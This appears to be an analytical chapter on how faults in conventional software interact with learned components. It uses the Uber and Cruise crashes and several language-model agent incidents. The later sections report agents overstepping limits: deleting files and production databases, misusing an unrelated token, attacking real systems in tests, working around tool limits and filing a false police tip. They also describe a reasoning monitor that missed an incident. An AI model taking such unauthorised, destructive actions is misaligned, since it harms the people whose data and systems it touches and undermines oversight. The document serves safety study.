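Separate analysis may be good enough for brief, random bit flips. Cosmic radiation doesn't depend on what the camera films, so the flips are plausibly independent of the image, and a single corrupted image rarely matters. The hardware team can supply the rate of these errors, and the detector team can supply the share that changes the detector's output. Separate analysis doesn't work for errors in stored weights or shared memory, which can affect a long run of images or many users at once.

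Model errors are clearly not independent of sensor faults. π0.5 failed in fewer than 5 per cent of trials when its wrist camera worked and in every trial when the camera was frozen from the start. An error rate measured on working hardware therefore cannot be used to estimate the error rate with a frozen camera. The condition that combinations cause no extra harm is also doubtful, because a robot that relies on an object's usual position may cope when the object is hidden but fail if somebody has also moved it.

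Independence also failed in the Tesla crashes, because the conditions that impaired the cameras made the monitor fail at the same time. It is not yet clear whether the interface description was complete, and NHTSA asks for that description in many of its questions. The condition on safeguards failed most seriously. The driver was supposed to correct the driving model's errors but depended on the monitor to know when the cameras had become unreliable. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor gave that warning too late or not at all.

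## Conventional logic that acts on a learned component's output: two vehicle crashes

A learned component's output usually passes through hand-written software before it moves anything. A detector identifies objects in each image, and conventional code then determines whether two detections are of the same person, how long to wait before braking, what to do after a collision and where to stop when something goes wrong. Whoever writes these rules has to make assumptions about the model's errors. If those assumptions are wrong, a rule can turn a minor error into a serious one, even though nothing has broken.

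Investigators have documented this in two crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street.

### What the rules assume

The software of the delivery robot might contain four such rules:

| Rule | Assumption about the detector | Error that defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|
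| Link successive detections to work out where somebody is going | A person keeps the same label | The label switches between "person" and "trolley" |
| Wait before braking hard, in case of a false alarm | The detector finds real people early | The detector finds somebody late |
| After a collision, use the last reported position to judge which side the robot hit | The detector still works at very close range | The person is too low or too close to see |
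| After a collision, move to the wall to keep the corridor clear | The detector would report anybody in the way | Somebody is lying under the robot |

The tracking rule matters because the software needs at least two positions of the same person to calculate speed and direction. If it discards the earlier positions whenever the label changes, someone crossing the corridor seems to be standing still.

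Whether the delay is dangerous depends on how far away the detector finds somebody. It normally does so at 3 metres, which leaves the robot 2 seconds to spare, so a one-second delay is harmless. If it finds somebody only at 1.5 metres, the robot has half a second to spare, and the same delay leads to a collision unless the emergency stop works. An engineer who tests the delay with a detector that performs normally will find nothing wrong with it.

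### Tempe: a classification that kept changing

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published the official account of the Tempe crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then classified her as follows:

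| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
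| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two rules produced these paths. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no known movement. The software also assigned a typical goal to most kinds of object, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary.

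At 1.5 seconds, the software detected that the supposedly stationary object was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. By 1.2 seconds she had moved further into the lane, and that plan was no longer possible.

A stable classification would not necessarily have saved her. When the software classified her as a vehicle twice in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, which was also wrong. Even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road and could predict such a crossing only from continuous tracking.

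Uber's staff knew that people cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised pedestrian dummies. The operators' trainers knew about the jaywalking, but the rules for predicting paths did not account for it.

### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then followed a fixed procedure:

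1. It withheld braking for one second, which the NTSB calls action suppression. During this time the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. Otherwise the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

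Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was legitimate, but the delay applied mainly when the software had recognised a danger late, because early recognition leaves time for gentle braking. The car therefore lost a second in the situations where it had the least time to react.

In Tempe the delay lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the impact. The alert came only when the delay ended, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

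The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered at least as much as the delay. Deceleration could rise by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. A simple calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 kilometres an hour.

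After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the second limit from 5 to 20. With that change, the same late recognition would have led to an impact at about 38 kilometres an hour. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, so this doesn't show how the new rule would perform at the speed of the crash.

### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

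The procedure depended on the human operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

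Uber had made this safeguard weaker than it needed to be. Its system did not alert the operator when action suppression began. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, partly because a new tablet made it easier to record events. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had evidence that some were not watching the road.

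Research cited by the NTSB also finds that people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails. Improving the driving software can therefore make the operator less reliable. If one team tested the software and another tested the operators, both could miss this effect, because operators in training expect something to happen.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo to decide which system would have priority.

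Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 69 kilometres an hour, the highest speed at which the system was designed to protect pedestrians. But the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a track at the correct speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

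In the simulation, Volvo's system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference between the two systems therefore came from their braking rules rather than from earlier recognition.

Of the four conditions for separate analysis, the one on safeguards failed most clearly in Tempe. The braking rule relied on the operator, who relied on the automation, and Uber had switched off the brakes that didn't depend on either. The condition on combinations also failed. The software discarded earlier positions, which would have done no harm if its classifications had been stable. They were unstable, which would have done much less harm if the software had kept those positions. The combination hid the woman's movement for more than four seconds.

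Independence also failed, if it applies to protective rules as well as faults, because late recognition triggered the delay. It is unclear what Uber's teams had documented about the interface between classification and tracking, so the crash doesn't show whether their description of it was complete.

### San Francisco: a person who disappeared from the software's view

The main technical source on the San Francisco crash is an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise filed it with California's Public Utilities Commission, along with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent often works for defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both documents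 and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. An unoccupied Cruise car was accelerating towards the crosswalk, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The Cruise car's learned prediction model forecast that she would leave its lane before it arrived. The car kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

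She cleared the lane, as forecast, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. By then, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's, but it had no rule for using the predictions to assess what might happen if the Nissan hit her.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second later, the Cruise car's software lost track of her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She fell into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software sent its first braking command about half a second after she fell into the lane, and the car was travelling at 30 kilometres an hour when it hit her.

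Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact. That left no time to react to her fall. However, if a rule had told the car to slow as soon as the Nissan hit her, the car would have had about two seconds in which to start braking. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

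### How the car came to move again

After the contact, Cruise's software had to choose whether the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was or pull over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side.

Cruise's engineers had allowed for one kind of perception error. The collision software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The car had stopped recognising the woman as a person, but because of this rule the error did not affect the response.

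They had not allowed enough for an error in her position. The software used tracking information from just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The woman was lying so close to the car that the relevant lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side collision and instructed the car to pull over.

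There was a second error, in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no reason to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software concluded that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It says that with a correct map the car would probably have stayed where it was, despite the first error.

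The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and began to move again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres an hour. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

A pause of 0.05 seconds is far too short for a person to intervene. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, because a vehicle's surroundings are highly uncertain after a collision.

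Pulling over is a fallback, and engineers usually call its result a minimal risk condition. According to Koopman, the term overstates the safety of that result, because it means only that the vehicle has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. Reaching that stop may require driving, and a car that has just hit somebody may have lost the information it needs to drive safely.

Cruise also had an incentive to keep its cars moving. Critics in San Francisco had complained about its stranded taxis, which blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

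### A wrong diagnosis that stopped the car

According to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report, Cruise's engineers told a meeting the next day that the car's programming allowed it to move up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). They said it stopped after 20 feet because its systems had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

The sensor was working. One wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, so it turned at a different speed from the others. A conventional diagnostic compared the wheel speeds, and the growing difference put the car into a degraded mode 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest 3 seconds later.

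The diagnostic limited the harm, but engineers can't count it as a safeguard against dragging somebody. If the woman had been lying further from the wheel, all four wheels might have turned at the same speed, and the car could have continued.

An improvement to the diagnostic could also have removed the protection. If the team responsible for the wheels had changed the diagnostic to distinguish a slipping wheel from a broken sensor, cars would no longer have stopped unnecessarily on wet roads, and the team's tests would have shown fewer false alarms. Nobody would have had a reason to test whether the old version sometimes stopped a car with a person underneath.

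### The recall and its estimate

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of the company's driverless software. The report placed the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. With the updated subsystem, the car would have stayed stationary.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

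Cruise based the estimate on past driving data and simulations. The crash happened after little more than five million miles of driving. If such events occur once every 10 million miles, the chance of at least one in that distance is about 40 per cent. If they occur once every 100 million miles, it is about 5 per cent. One event isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher end of the range better.

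The recall corrected the collision response but did not address other weaknesses, including the mislabelled map and the planning software's failure to consider a collision between two other road users. NHTSA accepted the recall and closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise had ceased operations by then, so there is no road experience to show how well the remedy worked.

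### Which parts were learned

Exponent describes Cruise's prediction model as based on deep learning. Most of Exponent's description of perception is redacted, so it isn't clear how much of the tracking was learned. The collision detection subsystem compares sensor data with a threshold, ranks the severity and selects a manoeuvre. This sounds like conventional software, but Exponent doesn't say so in the public text.

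The record on Uber's car is less specific. The NTSB mentions machine learning as part of how companies develop such systems but doesn't attribute the classifications in the crash to it. The classifier was probably learned, since developers rarely write object recognition by hand. The rules on earlier positions, goals and delayed braking are the kind of design decisions that programmers write explicitly.

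Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. The car had issued a recalibration request for one camera that morning, and technicians had recalibrated it and confirmed the result with tests. Koopman takes Exponent's finding as a reason to consider functional insufficiencies as well as faults. But a wrong entry in a map is a defect in a conventional component, like a wrong number in a program. Whether the crash involved a fault therefore depends on whether "fault" is defined to include errors in data.

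If the tracking was at least partly learned, three of the four conditions failed in San Francisco. The collision response was supposed to limit the harm when perception had gone wrong, but it relied on perception to locate the impact. The errors were not independent, because the woman was close to the ground, which both hid her from the lidars and made the correct response more urgent. The car moved because the position and the map were both wrong, and a correct map would probably have prevented it from moving. The redactions make it impossible to judge the fourth condition, the interface description.

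### Whether these were simply design errors

A simpler explanation for both crashes is that the companies made plain mistakes that any competent analysis would have found, whether it started from the learned components or the conventional ones. Uber's organisation gives this some support, because its self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan at the time of the crash. Uber's crash therefore provides little evidence about how well separate analysis works when people do it properly.

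We can test this explanation by asking what a reviewer would have needed to know to see the danger in each design choice.

| Design choice or error | What a reviewer needed to know |
|---|---|
| Uber's car did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable | The braking rule |
| Uber's software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | The prediction rules and how people cross roads |
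| Uber's software discarded earlier positions when a classification changed | How often classifications changed |
| Uber's software withheld braking for one second | How often alarms were false, and how late the software recognised real dangers |
| Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of a lane | The map and the street |
| Cruise's car could drive on after hitting a possible person | The fallback rule |
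| Cruise's software used tracking to locate an impact | How well tracking worked at very close range |

An ordinary review could have found four of the seven without any knowledge of how the perception software behaved, so the simpler explanation accounts for much of what went wrong.

The other three look reasonable to anyone who examines only the learned component or only the conventional code. Discarding old positions makes sense if a new classification usually means that they belonged to a different object. The classifier's developers may not worry much about a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle", because the car still detects that something is there. Someone can see the danger only by considering how often the classification changes together with what the tracking rule does after each change.

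A conventional engineer could have asked the classifier's developers for that frequency. That would have been competent work, but also joint analysis, so the disagreement is partly about what to call it. A team that writes rules for using a model's output needs to know how the model's errors are distributed over time, distance and type, which an average error rate doesn't show.

Hindsight also makes the errors look more obvious than they were. After a regulator asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision, Cruise employees called such questions "insane hypotheticals", according to Luu. Few analysts would have listed a pedestrian thrown over one car into the path of another. But they didn't need to predict that sequence to list the much simpler hazard of a person lying in front of the car, too close for the lidar, which can also happen when someone trips or faints.

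Koopman also argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. This is right for where a person might be after a collision, since there are only a few possibilities. It is harder to apply to everything that might happen beforehand, because engineers have to stop listing scenarios somewhere.

Some rules avoid the problem because they are safe whatever the model reports. If a car stays still after any contact until a person has checked around and under it, nobody needs to know how well its tracking works at close range. But this rule would block streets more often, and staying still on a railway crossing could be deadly. Uber faced a similar choice. Braking hard at every alarm would have removed the need to study how late the software recognised real dangers, but it would have caused more needless stops. If a company can't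 accept such drawbacks, it has to use a rule that depends on the model's output, and its engineers then have to analyse that rule together with the model's errors.

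## Faults in the software around language models

In the two cars, hand-written rules acted on the output of a learned component. In a language-model agent, conventional software acts on the model's output and also supplies the text from which the model chooses its next action. One fault in that software can therefore affect a long series of decisions.

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with scaffolding, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The agent then works in a loop:

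1. The scaffolding assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and the history of the session.
2. The model writes its next action, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. The scaffolding checks whether it may run the action, and runs it.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the history as text.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of an action.

The model usually retains nothing between passes through the loop except what the scaffolding puts in the prompt. If the history wrongly states that a folder exists, the model can discover the mistake only from other text in the prompt or by running another command. The false statement also stays in the history, so it can still mislead the model many steps later.

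### How scaffolding faults enlarge model errors

Suppose an agent manages the office building's delivery robots. It reads their logs, schedules deliveries and runs commands on the server that controls the fleet.

| Scaffolding fault | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| It reports a failed command as a success | The command to switch off a robot fails, but the agent tells a mechanic that the robot is off |
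| It supplies old notes | The agent restarts a robot that its notes place on the charging dock, although the robot is now in a corridor |
| It cuts off long output | The model receives the first 100 of 400 brake-test results and reports that all brakes passed |
| It retries automatically | The reply to a delivery order gets lost, the scaffolding sends the order three more times, and four robots set off |
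| It grants too many permissions | The agent raises the robots' speed limit to clear a backlog of parcels, although its job never required access to that setting |
| It leaves backups within reach | The agent deletes old maps to free disk space, and the backup copies with them |

False success reports, old notes and shortened output raise P(M|F), the probability of a model error when the fault is present. Retries, broad permissions and exposed backups can leave the model's input unchanged but make a bad action more harmful, which raises P(H|F, M), the probability of harm when both the fault and a model error are present.

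When a command fails, an ordinary script usually stops or follows a branch that its author wrote in advance, while an agent may try something that nobody planned. People use agents partly for this reason, since a mistyped file name no longer stops the whole job, but it also means that a harmless fault can lead to a harmful action.

### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that the agent's command to create the folder failed and that the agent continued as if the folder existed. Only the last file survived, according to Slashdot's summary of Gupta's account.

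Moving a file to an existing folder puts the file inside it, but if the folder doesn't exist, the computer may treat the destination as a new name for the file. Ten files moved one after another to the same missing folder can then all receive the same name, with each replacing the one before.

The conventional fault was the failure to create the folder, perhaps without a clear error message. The model's error was treating the moves as successful without checking that the folder existed. The missing safeguard was a move command that refuses to overwrite files, or a separate copy of the files.

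It is uncertain whether the scaffolding hid the failure. The claim that the command "likely failed silently" comes from an explanation that the model generated afterwards, which can be wrong. The explanation is quoted in a discussion of Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. If the scaffolding did return an error message and the model misread it, the conventional software contributed less to the failure.

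According to the same output, security constraints prevented the agent from searching outside the project folder. If so, the agent could send files to a place it couldn't inspect, and a restriction meant to limit damage also blocked an obvious check.

### Instructions that permissions did not enforce

In the same month, the technology investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, which provides tools for building software, had deleted a company database. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) quotes the apology from Replit's chief executive, who said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

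This record doesn't identify a conventional fault that came first, but it does show a missing safeguard. The agent could still run destructive commands during the freeze, so no permission or lock was enforcing it, and the freeze depended on the model following an instruction.

Written warnings have a similar weakness. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which a settings file pointed to a production database, the live database that customers use. An agent's request to change one field ended with the deletion of 87 tables. The software had displayed a warning, but the warning named the option for overriding it. That information is useful to a person, but an agent trying to complete a command can treat it as the next instruction.

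### A cleanup that deleted a course platform

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev gives a much more detailed account of a deletion. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deleted the platform on which DataTalks.Club runs its courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

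Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it is responsible for. The deletion followed from several individually understandable steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to create duplicates.
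2. He stopped the process and asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent then proposed to delete the duplicates through Terraform, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform deleted everything in the state file it now had.

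While the state file was missing, the only damage was some unwanted duplicates. The deletion command became dangerous when the file returned, because the agent continued a cleanup that had started under the other file. Fortune (2026) gave an incomplete explanation when it attributed the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

The conventional fault was a state file that existed on only one computer. The agent erred by running the deletion without comparing its targets with the duplicates it had already identified. The missing safeguards were deletion protection and backups that a Terraform command could not remove. The automated snapshots were deleted with the database, and Grigorev recovered the data only because Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a snapshot that he could not see. Restoring the data took 24 hours.

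The model had also given Grigorev good advice earlier, recommending separate infrastructure for his new website, but he combined it with his existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He calls the incident his own fault and says that letting the agent run Terraform commands removed the last safety layer. He had seen the agent's proposal to use Terraform for the deletion and did not stop it because it looked logical, so a human approval step alone might not have helped.

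Grigorev now runs such commands himself. He also keeps the state file in shared storage and tests every night whether a backup can be restored.

### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

On 24 April 2026, another agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. The company provides software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

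The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It authorised the deletion with a token from an unrelated file. A token is a stored code that works like a password. PocketOS had created this one to manage web addresses, but the token also permitted deletions throughout the account. The volume turned out to hold production data.

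According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface, which scripts normally used, deleted the volume at once. Immediate deletion made some sense when a script's author had already decided what it should delete, but the agent used the same interface without anyone having made that decision.

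Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about parts of the conventional failure. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that all recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says Railway had copies at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

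The recovery supports Railway's claim that usable copies existed. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, and Tom's Hardware reproduces his confirmation on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. But a backup that the customer can't find or restore gives little protection during an outage. Crane's customers spent a Saturday without reservation records for the people who came to collect cars.

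The initial conventional fault was the mismatched credentials, and the broad token let a bad decision become a deletion. The model's error was deleting a volume without checking which environment used it or asking for permission. A narrower token or a delay on deletions made through the programming interface would have been an effective safeguard. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to the interface.

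Crane had also given the agent written safety rules. When he asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had violated. This shows that the text was available to it at that point, but not why it had acted as it did. Crane concluded that instructions are advisory and that permissions have to enforce the limits, which follows from the deletion alone.

### Three serving bugs

Conventional faults can also make a model's answers worse without causing a single conspicuous loss. Starting in August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received poor answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, attributes the decline entirely to bugs in the software that serves the models.

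The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August to how traffic was distributed made the bug more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

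The average share understates the effect on some users, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. An agent might make 50 requests during a task. If each request independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, a third of tasks would include at least one misrouted request, but fewer than one in a thousand would include four or more. If the first request determined the server for the whole task, all 50 requests would go to the wrong server in 0.8 per cent of tasks. The average share is the same in both cases, but an agent is much more likely to recover from one poor answer than from 50.

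The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how the serving software chose each token, a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one of the most likely. A fast, approximate method of finding those tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked this bug. In August 2025, engineers fixed the problem that the workaround was meant to address and removed the workaround as unnecessary, which exposed the bug in the approximate method.

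Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because, in Anthropic's words, Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". The evaluation results were also noisy, the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

### Faults hidden by recovery

When the model recovers from a fault, the fault does less harm but is harder to find. Suppose the fleet agent fails 50 of every 1,000 tasks for ordinary reasons, and a new scaffolding fault would make it fail ten more. If the model recovers from nine of those ten, failures rise only from 50 to 51.

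Engineers would need about 750,000 tasks with the fault and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the model never recovered, failures would rise to 60, and about 8,000 tasks of each kind would be enough. Counting the faulty tool results would be much easier than looking for their effect on completed tasks.

Changing the model can expose a hidden fault in the scaffolding. If a cheaper model recovers from the fault in only five of the ten affected tasks, failures rise to 55. The engineers would probably blame the new model for the whole increase, although the scaffolding fault was there before.

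Recovery also works only when the damage is reversible. An agent that reads the wrong file can read the right one next, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. A high recovery rate on ordinary coding tasks is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to give the agent permission to delete things.

The persistence that helps an agent recover from errors can also cause harm. At PocketOS, the agent was trying to get around a credential mismatch when it deleted the volume. Abdelwahab observes that an agent often continues after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. If engineers count only completed tasks, they would reward persistence whether the workaround was harmless or dangerous. They can distinguish the two with experiments that inject tool failures.

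### An agent without its earlier reasoning

A later fault at Anthropic affected an agent's memory. Claude writes out reasoning while working on a task, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the history, so the model has access to both its earlier actions and the reasons for them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug introduced on 26 March 2026, when engineers tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a user had been inactive for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete older reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every subsequent turn. Users reported that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

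The same loss would matter for the fleet agent. Suppose the agent takes a robot out of service because its brakes are worn, and the scaffolding keeps the command but deletes the reasoning. The history then shows only that the agent disabled the robot. When deliveries fall behind, the model may put the robot back into service because it no longer has its earlier conclusion about the brakes, even if that conclusion was sound.

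Several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Repeated deletion also prevented the software from reusing stored input, which probably explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Separate teams for costs and answer quality could each have received half of the evidence.

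Two other changes contributed to the complaints. On 4 March Anthropic had deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but in a later, broader set of evaluations, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped 3 per cent on one of them. The company had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

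Anthropic also had two models review the faulty code. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Better models can therefore help repair scaffolding, although one successful review after the fact doesn't show how many other bugs they would find.

### Test machines connected to the internet

Companies can also misjudge whether a failure was conventional or came from the model. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to it. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means scaffolding.

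Anthropic revised that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident and examining the first three more closely. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also identified two kinds of model error, which were interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Part of the evidence came from rerunning a model from selected points in the record with altered information. Stronger signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The same conventional fault therefore exposed different weaknesses in different models.

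Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended. It also holds that a model should behave appropriately when other protections fail. These positions are compatible because the harm required both an open connection and a model that misused it.

The assessment also found that one type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a test, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated. Another monitor, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably detected the behaviour in Anthropic's tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents too.

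### Working around restrictions

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data and got around limits in one of its own tools. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects outside the company, and it withheld some details to protect the organisations involved.

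A test can cause harm even when no component is broken. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The test gave the model access to live pages but apparently did not prevent it from submitting a sensitive form.

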